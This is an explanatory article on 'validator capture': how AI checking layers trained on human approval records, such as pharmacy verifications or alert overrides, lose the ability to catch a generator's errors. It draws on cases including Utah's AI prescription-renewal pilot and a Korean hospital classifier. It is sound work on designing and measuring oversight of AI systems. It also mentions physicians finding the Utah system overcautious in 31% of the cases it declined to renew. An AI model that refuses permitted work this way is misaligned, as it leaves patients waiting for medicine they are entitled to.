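# Validator capture: how an AI checking layer learns to approve what it should catch

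## What a checking layer is, and what it means for one to be captured

A checking layer, or validator, is a component that approves or blocks an AI system's outputs before they take effect. The system being checked is called the generator. The checking layer is there because the generator makes mistakes, and some of them do harm. In a hospital, the generator might propose a drug order, and the checking layer might compare the dose with the patient's kidney function. In a software company, the generator might write a change to a program, and the checking layer decides whether the change goes in.

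Validator capture is one way a checking layer can fail. A layer that learns from records of what people approved can become good at predicting approval while remaining, or becoming, poor at detecting errors. The term is not established, and most of the relevant research appears under other names.

### From proposal to action

The generator proposes an action, say an order for a blood thinner twice a day. The proposal goes to the checking layer, which approves it, blocks it, or returns it with a reason so the generator can try again. A person may then review everything the layer let through, only what it flagged, or nothing. The pharmacy then dispenses the drug. The approval record is the stored history of which outputs people or software approved and which they rejected.

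The check has to come before the action is executed. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call the point between a proposed action and its execution the action boundary. They explain that it matters because a reader can discard a wrong answer, whereas a wrong action writes false information into a record that other people rely on.

Medical AI systems differ in how much human review they keep. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes agents that may draft and queue orders but cannot execute anything until a clinician has reviewed it. In a Utah pilot, where an AI system renews existing prescriptions, physicians began by reviewing every recommendation. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations,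 according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. This review is meant to be temporary. Doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system handles renewals in that class by itself, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The early reviews are used to decide whether later ones are necessary. A history of approvals can also be used to train a checking layer.

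### Where the standard comes from

A checking layer compares each output with some standard of what is acceptable. The four main types of layer get that standard from different places.

Fixed rules get their standard from the people who write them, usually based on a drug label, a law or a local policy. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a strict version for medical devices. The AI agent may inspect, summarise and propose, but deterministic rules fix what it can see, what it can propose and what effects can follow, which do not include writing to a device. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment for data-science agents, the "validator layer" is a set of narrow, auditable checks, including one for models fitted on data reserved for testing them. Such rules stay the same until someone edits them, whatever people approve in the meantime.

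A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples to sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. It learns whatever standard the labels express. The labels in *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark and training set for medication checks, are based on reference works. Its 5,001 scenarios cover 87 common medications and were generated from entries in two drug databases, then checked by people. A hospital could instead base its labels on its own pharmacists' decisions. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* recommends a queue in which pharmacists accept, modify or dismiss a model's suggestions and give a short reason, and it lists "supervision signals for iterative model improvement" as one benefit. Reusing these decisions is sensible because pharmacists make them anyway, and it turns the record of their approvals into training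 data.

A language model acting as judge reads the proposed action and returns a verdict. Its standard comes from its instructions, the evidence it sees, and its general training. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much the evidence matters. She took correct runs by clinical agents, made 416 copies that each contained one deliberate error, and had six judges assess copies and originals separately. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they could see the agent's actions and the health record's responses, false alarms fell to 7%. With this evidence, they flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than the correct originals in cases where the error had left the final answer unchanged. Replacing the judges' general instruction with a clinical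 safety checklist made far less difference.

A human reviewer draws on professional training, the law and local custom. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, a hospital pharmacist verifying an order weighs dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs. Inspectors of American hospitals expect this review before dispensing, with few exceptions. In practice, the standard is less uniform. In a Malaysian hospital, *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* counted interventions on 3.3% of 357,760 electronic prescriptions, but the rate was 6.2% on wards with their own pharmacist and 1.0% on wards without one. The wards may have differed in other ways, but differences in the prescriptions alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

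Designers often use several of these types together. For radiology, *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining uncertainty estimates, agreement between independent models, logical constraints and human review of a share of the outputs, with clinicians taking over doubtful cases.

### Ten thousand medication orders

Suppose an AI system in a hospital proposes 10,000 medication orders a month, of which 200 are harmful. A pharmacist reviews every order. She stops 140 of the harmful ones and approves the other 60 by mistake; these 60 are false approvals. Her catch rate, the share of harmful outputs that a check stops (statisticians call it sensitivity), is 70%. For simplicity, assume she never rejects a harmless order, so her false alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that a check blocks or flags, is zero. The month's approval record contains 9,860 approvals and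 140 rejections.

The hospital now trains a validator on this record and scores it by how often its verdicts agree with the pharmacist's. A validator that approves everything agrees on 9,860 of 10,000 orders, or 98.6%, and catches none of the harmful orders. One that copies the record perfectly agrees every time, catches 70% of the harmful orders, and repeats all 60 of the pharmacist's misses. The table compares these two with two other imaginary validators. Its last column assumes that the pharmacist still reviews every order as before.

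| Validator | Harmful orders it blocks (of 200) | Catch rate | Agreement with the record | Harmful orders that pass both validator and pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 98.6% | 60 |
| Copies the record | 140 | 70% | 100% | 60 |
| Blocks only the pharmacist's 60 misses | 60 | 30% | 98.0% | 0 |
| Blocks every harmful order and nothing else | 200 | 100% | 99.4% | 0 |

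Together with the pharmacist, the validator in the third row would remove every harmful order. Yet it agrees with the record less often than a validator that does nothing, because it differs from the record on 200 orders, the 60 it blocks and the 140 it lets pass. Even the perfect detector scores below the copy. A hospital that chose its validator by agreement would rank the copy first, although it adds nothing to the pharmacist's work, and the third-row validator last, although it would catch every harmful order the pharmacist missed. The hospital couldn't see its mistake from the record, because the 60 false approvals look like any other approvals there.

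These figures are invented, but the rejection rate of 1.4% is realistic. It is within the range of the Malaysian wards and close to the rate at a South Korean hospital. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that pharmacists there had intervened over errors in 812 of 75,200 orders for blood thinners, or 1.1%.

### The definition

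Validator capture happens when a checking layer loses its ability to detect the generator's errors because it is trained on approvals that the process it checks has shaped.

The training signal is whatever the developers adjust the layer to match. For a classifier, this is its labels, but other types of layer can acquire a training signal less openly. A hospital that switches off the alerts its doctors most often override is fitting its fixed rules to approvals by hand. Developers who reword a judge's instructions until its verdicts match past decisions are doing the same to a language model. Approvals are decisions to let an output through, whereas outcome labels are based on what later turned out to be true, regardless of who approved the output.

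The checked process consists of the generator and the people and software that handle its outputs before they are acted on. This process shapes the approvals because the generator's proposals determine which cases enter the record, and the reviewers decide the verdict on each. If the validator's own verdicts also enter the record, it is trained on them in the next round, and repeated retraining can make the loss worse.

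Measuring a loss also requires a baseline. The fairest one is the same model trained on the same cases, but with outcome labels instead of approvals. The two models should be compared at the same false alarm rate, because any validator could catch more by blocking more. If the outcome-trained model catches 90% of the harmful orders and the approval-trained model catches 70%, the 20-point difference is the effect of capture. If both catch 70%, the misses have another cause, perhaps that neither model receives certain laboratory results.

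A validator that approves everything is not always captured. If 200 of 10,000 orders are harmful, approving every order agrees with perfect outcome labels 98.0% of the time. A badly trained model could therefore settle on that policy simply because harm is rare, even if it was never trained on the pharmacist's approvals. A validator that copies the pharmacist is a clearer case of capture, provided that better labels would have taught it to catch some of the 60 harmful orders she missed.

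### The names of the parts

The word "capture" recalls regulatory capture, the economists' term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees. A training signal alone can cause validator capture, without any motive to serve the system being checked.

Researchers have studied the parts of validator capture separately. In lending, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats loan default as a proxy label, a stand-in for creditworthiness, which nobody measures directly, and examines how the reliability of that proxy may change over time. The problem of selective labels arises when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a bank does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Verification bias is the related problem in medical testing, where only some patients get the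 definitive test. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough scrutiny. Two systems have correlated errors if they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. In chatbot training, reward over-optimisation occurs when a model learns to get high scores from an automatic scorer in ways its designers did not want.

Futurium's essay *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* gives the closest description of the whole process. In it, a "governance agent" that monitors a workflow learns slowly because the workflow tolerates only some kinds of interruption, which filters the agent's training signal. Meanwhile, the monitored agent gets better at operating in ways that the governance agent misses. The essay's argument is theoretical, so measurements have to come from other sources.

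Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses "capture" differently, to mean that an auditor is persuaded within a single exchange. In a run of 150 borderline cases, one AI system defended a decision to an AI auditor, which could then revise its verdict. In about 12% of the relevant cases, the auditor moved from suspicion to some form of approval without receiving new evidence. It had learned nothing from past approvals, and a fresh copy would have started the next case just as suspicious.

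"Validation" is also ambiguous. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the usual drug-development sense, to mean evidence that a system is fit for its intended use. In its framework, human review is another control that needs validating.

### Two layered designs

The radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues tested a two-stage checking layer in a simulated hospital system, where six AI agents wrote entries such as follow-up notes. The first stage checked each proposed entry against eleven fixed rules, such as that a cited report must exist and be current. In the second stage, a language model compared the entries that passed with all the documents available to the agent. If an entry was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice. In one episode, an agent documenting a scan that showed a blood clot in the lung tried to add a finding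 from the previous day's chest X-ray, marked as already communicated. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. Serious errors occurred in 19.4% of episodes with only basic permissions in place, 16.7% with the rules added, and 13.2% with both the rules and the language model. The researchers froze the language-model checker before the main runs, so it learned nothing from approvals and the study could not have produced capture.

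The South Korean system, by contrast, does learn from past review. The generator is the hospital's doctors, and the checking layer supports a pharmacist who makes the decision. One component consists of 44 patient-specific rules and 1,129 drug-interaction rules, drawn from official labelling and drug databases. The other is a classifier that Jeong and colleagues trained on the 75,200 orders to predict whether a pharmacist would intervene. If a rule fires, the order receives a risk of 1; otherwise it receives the classifier's estimate. The team tuned the classifier mainly for accuracy, although approving every order would have been 98.9% accurate. On the validation days, when at least two pharmacists reviewed every order, the combined system still flagged between 19% and 32% of orders, including all 120 that the reviewers judged to need intervention. This result shows agreement with pharmacists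 who were checking carefully over a few days. The team did not track patient outcomes, and they acknowledge that the interventions pharmacists document in routine work may miss errors that nobody recognised.

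## What approval records measure and what they leave out

The South Korean classifier estimates how likely a pharmacist is to intervene in an order, but a hospital deciding whether to give a drug needs to know how likely the order is to do harm. The two probabilities differ when pharmacists miss harmful orders or intervene for reasons other than preventing harm, and the approval record alone does not show by how much.

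### Four approvals, one label

Suppose a pharmacist approves four orders for the same blood thinner in one afternoon. For the first, she looks up the patient's kidney function, works out the right dose and confirms that the order matches. For the second, she does the same but reads last month's result instead of this morning's, and passes a dose that is now too high. She approves the third in a batch with a dozen others, without opening it. The fourth looks odd, but forty orders are waiting and someone from a ward is on the phone, so she approves it anyway.

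Only the first approval is good evidence that an order is safe. The third is not evidence either way, and the fourth is, if anything, faint evidence of a problem, because she hesitated. But the record contains four identical entries, so a model trained on it will treat all four as examples of acceptable orders.

Rejections also happen for a mix of reasons. *Descriptive Analysis of Inpatient Pharmacist Interventions at a Tertiary Care Military Hospital* sorted a year of interventions at a Saudi hospital into clinical ones, such as those over a dose or a duplicated drug, and non-clinical ones. The non-clinical interventions included problems with drug availability and orders that doctors had entered in the wrong part of the system, such as an intravenous drug in the section for oral medicines. A model trained on all the interventions would learn partly about the pharmacy's stock and the layout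 of its software.

Jeong and colleagues could avoid some of this because pharmacists at the South Korean hospital record structured reasons when they intervene. The team counted an order as an error only if the pharmacist had intervened over a dose or unit, a duplicated treatment, or a drug that had to be stopped for safety. This makes the rejections more reliable as labels for errors, but it doesn't improve the approvals, because the pharmacists don't document why they didn't intervene.

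### When missed errors mislead a model

Suppose a share *h* of all orders of some kind are harmful, and the pharmacist catches a share *c* of the harmful ones. If she never rejects a harmless order, she rejects a share *h* × *c* of all orders of that kind. A model that learns her decisions well will therefore estimate *h* × *c*, which is lower than the *h* the hospital wants to know if she misses any harmful orders.

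If *c* is the same for every kind of order, this does little damage. The table splits the 10,000 monthly orders from the earlier example into three groups and compares two imaginary pharmacists, who each catch 140 of the 200 harmful orders.

| Kind of order | Orders | Harmful | Rejected by a pharmacist who catches 70% of harmful orders in both groups | Rejected by a pharmacist who catches 90% in the first group and 10% in the second |
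|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual dose | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 105 (3.5%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Recent fall in kidney function | 500 | 50 (10%) | 35 (7%) | 5 (1%) |
| All others | 6,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the first pharmacist's record underestimates every risk by 30% but ranks the groups correctly. If the hospital blocks or rechecks the orders with the highest scores, it will target the riskiest groups and may stop some harmful orders that she missed. The validator in the earlier example could not do this because it copied her verdict on each order. A model that learns general patterns can do better than the person who labelled its data, as long as that person's mistakes are spread evenly.

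The second pharmacist's mistakes are concentrated among patients whose kidneys have recently got worse. In her record, these patients' orders look less than a quarter as risky as the unusual doses, but they are actually twice as risky. Another year of her decisions would not correct this, because the model would only estimate the apparent risk more precisely.

The hospital cannot tell from the record which of these pharmacists it employs. A rejection rate of 1% among the kidney patients could mean that nearly all their orders are safe, or that she misses nearly all the harmful ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* also argues that observational medical data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests planned experiments, closer examination of a subset of the records, or, under some mild assumptions,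 a comparison with other health outcomes.

### Why false approvals stay in the record

When a pharmacist rejects an order, the doctor hears about it and may correct the order or defend it. Either way, someone reconsiders the case. When the pharmacist approves an order, the pharmacy dispenses the drug and the pharmacist moves on. A false approval comes to light only if the patient comes to harm, someone suspects the drug, and someone traces the problem back to the order. Even then, the order stays labeled as approved unless someone corrects the record. A patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner might also have bled on the right dose, so staff may never suspect the order. Most of the 60 false approvals will stay in the record, and the next model will learn from them as examples of good orders.

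Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied a related difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with bail as their main example. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Released defendants are also unrepresentative, because judges notice things in the courtroom that never reach the data. Among defendants who look alike on paper, the ones released may be safer, so an algorithm that has learned only from them could be too optimistic about the rest. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

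Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. If courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, a lenient judge releases many people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court learns what those people did. The researchers start with the defendants the lenient judge released and have the algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matches a strict judge's. They then compare how many of the defendants released by the algorithm fail with how many of those released by the strict judge do.

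A hospital could try the same comparison between lenient and strict pharmacists, but it would first need to collect patient outcomes. Nobody can observe what a rejected order would have done, so the evidence has to come from approved orders. Hospitals often fail to connect those orders with what happened to the patients, and without that connection a lenient pharmacist's approvals are uninformative.

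### Correcting the catch rate

Missing follow-up also distorts the measurement of a validator already in use. Suppose a validator flags 200 of the month's 10,000 orders, of which 140 are harmful and 60 are false alarms. Of the 9,800 orders it doesn't flag, another 60 are harmful. Its true catch rate is 140 of the 200 harmful orders, or 70%.

The hospital doesn't know this. Pharmacists examine every flagged order, so the hospital knows about the 140 harmful ones among them. If nobody examines the unflagged orders, the validator appears to have caught 100% of harmful orders. Suppose the hospital has experts review a random 980 of the 9,800 unflagged orders, and they find 6 harmful ones. The validator then appears to have caught 140 out of 146, or 96%. This figure is still badly wrong, because the hospital has examined all of the flagged orders but only a tenth of the others.

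The remedy is to count each harmful order found in the sample ten times. The 6 then stand for 60, and the catch rate is 140 / (140 + 60), or 70%. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, worked out this correction for medical tests, where doctors are more likely to order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. In general form, let *f* be the share of orders that the validator flags, *p* the share of flagged orders that are harmful, and *q* the share of unflagged orders that are harmful. Then:

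catch rate = *fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*)

Here *f* is 0.02, *p* is 0.70 and *q* is 6/980, which gives 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.006), or 70%.

The false alarm rate needs the same correction, but here the uncorrected figure is too high rather than too low. The validator had flagged 60 of the 1,034 harmless orders that experts examined, or 5.8%, but only 0.6% of all 9,800 harmless orders that month. Without the correction, the hospital would think its validator missed almost nothing and raised far too many false alarms. It might then loosen the validator, when the real problem is that the validator misses 30% of the harmful orders.

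Because harmful orders are rare, even a corrected estimate can be imprecise. Finding 6 in a sample of 980 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 130 harmful orders among the 9,800. The true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 52% to 86%.

The correction also assumes that the hospital chose the sample at random and that the experts' findings are right. If the experts reviewed only orders that had led to complaints, multiplying by ten would not give a valid estimate. If they overlooked 30% of the harmful orders in the sample, they would find about 4 instead of 6, and the estimated catch rate would rise to about 77%. If they missed the same kinds of errors as the validator, they could find no harmful orders, and the estimated catch rate would be 100%.

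### Models that learn from pharmacists and alerts

Researchers still build models from these records because they are large and readily available. Jeong and colleagues' classifier uses the patient's diagnoses, laboratory values and dosing details, so it has at least some of the information needed to recognize a dangerous order. The team split the 2020 data by order rather than by patient, so the same person's prescriptions could appear in both the training data and the tuning data. This could have inflated the early results.

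According to the review *Artificial intelligence in the field of pharmacy practice*, a model by Balestra and colleagues flags orders that need intervention using only information about how the ordering clinician interacts with the electronic health record. This behaviour may well predict errors, since someone who is rushed or using an unfamiliar menu is more likely to make one. Such a model could help a pharmacist decide which orders to read first, but it could not replace her, because two clinicians who used the record in the same way would get the same score even if one had ordered ten times the right dose.

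Another group of models learns from how physicians respond to alerts. When a doctor enters a risky order, the software may show a warning, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. An override is a kind of approval in which doctors approve their own orders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites override rates between 49% and 96%. It notes that overrides are often justified, but that some accompany medication errors and serious harm, including deaths. One explanation it considers is that clinicians receive too much information in too little time. If so, many overrides are given in a hurry, like the pharmacist's fourth approval.

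*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes an attempt to reduce people's tendency to stop paying attention when they see too many warnings. The researchers took 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan between August 2018 and May 2019. They trained several types of model on 80% of the prescriptions to predict the physicians' responses, and tested the models on the rest. A neural network performed best and was very good at distinguishing between the different responses.

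One reasonable argument for using such a model to hide alerts is that hiding a warning doctors would have ignored changes nothing for that patient and leaves the doctors more attention for the remaining warnings. But predictions are never certain, so the model will also hide warnings from some doctors who would have heeded them. The model also cannot distinguish mistaken past overrides from correct ones. If doctors habitually override a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, the model will learn to hide that warning.

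Override data can also help people improve the warnings. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) applied methods that show which factors drive a model's predictions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. If doctors nearly always override a warning for one type of patient, a specialist can ask whether the rule is wrong or the doctors are. In a companion study, *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise the comments that users leave when they override a warning. These comments include some of the reasons that a simple record of overrides leaves out.

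*Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) took its labels from errors that prescribers had caught themselves. A doctor who withdraws her own order presumably has a reason to think it was wrong, so her withdrawal is more direct evidence about the order than a colleague's failure to object. The labels still leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

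### Agreement with physicians in Utah

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, uses agreement with physicians to judge the AI system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists "physician concordance rate" among the benchmarks for the first phase but sets no minimum rate. When the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension, officials refused and invited the board to review the data with them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) singles out agreement rates and escalation figures for that review.

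The agreement keeps more human review than Becker's Hospital Review reported. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after it goes. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's later article *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a less demanding second phase, in which the company will sample only 10% of cases.

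When the first reviewing physician did not approve a recommended renewal, that physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The five-month agreement rate rises from 91% to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. But Fierce Healthcare describes a second review only for cases the first physician had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. Approving two thirds of those cases at random would have raised it by the same amount.

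Doctronic's earlier research has a similar gap. The agreement cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Experts reviewed cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. This is useful evidence about the disagreements, but it doesn't show how often the AI and the clinician agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

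Physicians in the pilot also judge whether a renewal is appropriate from information the AI has gathered. The system collects a photograph of the label or pill bottle, checks a prescription database, and asks the patient about symptoms, other drugs and recent medical events. If the patient forgets to mention a recent hospital stay and no other check reveals it, the physician may approve the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider. That access would make the physicians' agreement more informative if they used the record.

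The physicians who produced these results work with Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months into the pilot, says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and none was above "minor-to-moderate risk". The company must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, and it plans to review clinical outcomes every year. These measures are closer to outcome labels than agreement with physicians is, but they depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the renewal.

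The plan for ongoing review matters more than the early agreement rate. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, warn about systems in which doctors see only the cases the AI refers to them. They compare the doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. Utah's random samples in the third phase would let reviewers find mistakes the AI had not recognised, and the state could then correct its error rates using the method Begg and Greenes proposed. This works only if the reviewers look seriously for errors and have enough information to find them.

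Approvals could also affect how the system behaves. Physicians considered the AI overcautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more in response. Overcaution can leave patients without medicine while they wait. But if the company changes the system to match the physicians' verdicts without finding out whether the patients would have been safe, it is fitting the system to approvals. The state's data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says that the office isn't rushing to reduce it. The agreement proposes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, which would be a sounder basis for such changes.

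### The case for expert judgement

Hospitals still need experts, whose careful judgement is the best label available for many questions. Outcomes are slow to arrive and hard to interpret, since a patient can survive a dangerous dose by luck or bleed on the right dose. Outcomes are also missing for orders that pharmacists reject, because no hospital would fill those orders just to complete its data.

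A judgement made when the task is to find errors can differ a great deal from an approval made during a busy shift. The physicians' grades used to test MedVAL, a method for training language models to check medical text written by other models, are an example of the first kind. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, tested the method on 840 texts that 12 physicians had graded from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk). The physicians were asked to find errors and weren't told which texts contained deliberate ones. On the texts that several physicians graded, their agreement was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

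MedVAL does not use physicians' labels for training. A generator first writes a text, such as a summary of a radiology report, and then a second version into which it has been told to put errors of a chosen severity. The severity, *δ*, is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A validator then grades both versions without using that number. If *a* is its grade for the clean version and *b* its grade for the altered one, the pair gets an agreement score:

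score = 1 − [*a*² + (*b* − *δ*)² + (*b* − *a* − *δ*)²] / 6

The score is 1 if the validator gives the clean version a 0 and the altered version exactly *δ*. The researchers kept pairs that scored at least 0.9, which left 1,131 of 2,000 training examples when GPT-4o played both roles. They then trained GPT-4o and other models to reproduce the validator's assessments of those examples.

This is training on agreement, but unlike an approval record, it has a known error severity to compare the validator's scores against. The generator had instructions to make an error of that severity, so a validator that approved everything would score poorly on serious errors. If it gave both versions a 0 when *δ* was 0.67, the pair would score 0.85 and drop out of the training set.

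After training, the five models agreed with the physicians much more often. Their average F1 score for separating safe texts from unsafe ones rose from 66.2% to 82.8%. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. Much of the gain came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which had caught only 9% of unsafe texts before training. Without it, the average rose from about 79% to 83%. On the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, GPT-4o performed about as well as a single physician when scored on all four risk levels, within the margin the researchers had set.

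The results for GPT-4o on the safe-or-unsafe question are less encouraging, because training made it more lenient. Its catch rate fell from 83.5% to 79.2%, and its false alarm rate fell from 13.9% to 9.4%. These changes nearly cancel out, so there is little sign that it got better or worse at telling safe texts from unsafe ones. The filter may be part of the reason. It discards a pair if the generator failed to insert the requested serious error, but also if the validator failed to notice it. GPT-4o would then learn least from the errors it was worst at noticing. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the changes are only about twice the reported margins of two points.

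Another weakness of the test is that the generator also put deliberate errors into many of the texts the physicians graded, so the models might have learned to recognise the style of those errors. Aali and colleagues raise this concern, but they point to gains on three tasks left out of the training and on a separate benchmark of medical errors, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3%. The models also did worse where the physicians agreed less with each other. Physician agreement was only 0.56 on the task of condensing a patient's query into one question, and the models' scores on it were among their lowest. If experts disagree about what counts as an error, it is hard for a model to learn from them and hard to judge how well it has done.

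### When approval is a good proxy

Approval works best as a label when the reviewer has the necessary information, has time to use it, and reaches her verdict before seeing the validator's. If she sees the validator's verdict first, automation bias could lead her to repeat it. On the double-checked validation days in the South Korean study, the pharmacists' attention came close to this standard. Ordinary approvals from a busy shift are weaker evidence, even when the same pharmacists give them.

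The reviewer's misses also need to be spread fairly evenly across kinds of error. A pharmacist who catches 70% of every kind can produce better training data than one who catches 90% of the common errors and almost none of a rarer, more dangerous kind. A hospital can look for such gaps by having specialists reread a random sample of approved orders from each group of patients. It should choose specialists who are likely to notice what the first reviewer missed.

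Better records also help. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a dataset's documentation explain who decided on the labels and how they were produced, and that it flag labels left to individuals' discretion as being at high risk of bias. The hospital could record whether the pharmacist opened each medication order or approved it in a batch, and list her clinical objections separately from stock problems. When a false approval is discovered, someone should correct the label before the next model is trained on it.

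How good the proxy must be depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the second pharmacist in the table uses her model only to decide which orders to read first, its low score for the kidney patients delays her review of their orders by an hour or two. If the hospital lets her skip the lowest-scoring orders, the kidney patients' orders, one in ten of which is harmful, will be the next to go unreviewed after the 6,500 harmless ones.

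## How repeated retraining can wear a check away

So far the pharmacist has judged each order on her own, and the hospital has trained a validator on her verdicts. Once the validator is in use, she sees its verdict before giving hers, so her approvals depend partly on what it flagged. If the hospital retrains the validator on those approvals, some of its mistakes become labels in its training data.

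### One turn of the loop

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 monthly orders are harmful. The validator has a catch rate of 70%, so it flags 140 of the harmful orders and passes 60. The pharmacist has seen many pointless warnings, and she dismisses 14 of the 140 correct flags. She barely looks at orders without a flag and finds only one of the 60 harmful ones. The month's record lists 127 harmful orders as rejected and 73 as approved.

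The hospital trains the next validator on this record. If the new validator reproduces the labels, it catches 127 of every 200 harmful orders, or about 64%. The pharmacist gets fewer correct flags and has more errors to find by herself. She again dismisses some flags and finds almost none of the errors the validator missed, so the next record is even less accurate.

Automation bias explains only part of this. It leads the pharmacist to pass whatever the validator passed, so the validator's misses stay in the record. But if she upheld every correct flag, the catch rate would not fall below 70%, no matter how often the hospital retrained. It falls only if she dismisses more correct flags than she finds missed errors.

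### A simple model

Let *s* be the validator's catch rate and *u* the chance that a reviewer upholds a correct flag. Let *h* be the unaided catch rate, the share of harmful orders that people find when the validator has not flagged them. Reviewers reject a share *us* of all harmful orders by upholding flags, and another *h*(1 − *s*) by finding errors themselves. If the next validator reproduces these labels, then:

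next catch rate = *us* + *h*(1 − *s*) = *h* + (*u* − *h*)*s*

The catch rate stops changing at *h* / (1 − *u* + *h*). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that level by *u* − *h*. This model is an illustration, and its values are invented. The table starts from a catch rate of 70% and assumes that reviewers uphold 90% of correct flags.

| Unaided catch rate (*h*) | Validator's catch rate after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Level it tends to |
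|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 32% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| 10% | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 30% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the bottom row, retraining improves the validator slightly because the missed errors that reviewers find outnumber the correct flags they dismiss. The pharmacist dismisses 14 correct flags in the first round, so to break even she has to find 14 of the 60 missed orders, an unaided catch rate of about 23%.

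As the validator gets worse, more harmful orders reach patients, because any order the pharmacist approves goes to the ward. In the top row, about 73 harmful orders a month reach patients at the start and about 140 after ten rounds of retraining. When the pharmacist reviewed every order carefully without a validator, 60 a month reached patients.

The hospital would not see this in its agreement figures. A validator that reproduces its training labels agrees with them perfectly in every round. Comparing it with the pharmacist's latest verdicts would not help either. If we ignore false alarms, she disagrees with the first validator on about 15 orders a month, made up of 14 correct flags she dismisses and one error she finds that the validator missed. After ten rounds she disagrees on about 9, because the validator raises fewer correct flags for her to dismiss. Agreement rises from 99.85% to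 99.91% while the catch rate falls by more than half.

### When dismissed flags count as false alarms

Most trained validators give each order a score and flag those above a threshold. Hospitals adjust the threshold to keep the number of false alarms tolerable, and they usually count a flag as false if the reviewer dismissed it.

Suppose a hospital wants at least half of all flags to be correct. Its validator flags 280 orders a month, 140 harmful and 140 harmless, so it just meets the target. The pharmacist rightly dismisses the 140 harmless ones, but also dismisses 14 of the harmful ones. According to the record, only 126 of the 280 flags, or 45%, were correct. The hospital therefore raises the threshold until the validator flags 216 orders, of which 120 are harmful. The pharmacist upholds 108 of the harmful ones, which is half of the 216 flags. The hospital has cut the catch rate from 70%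 to 60% to meet a target that its validator was already meeting.

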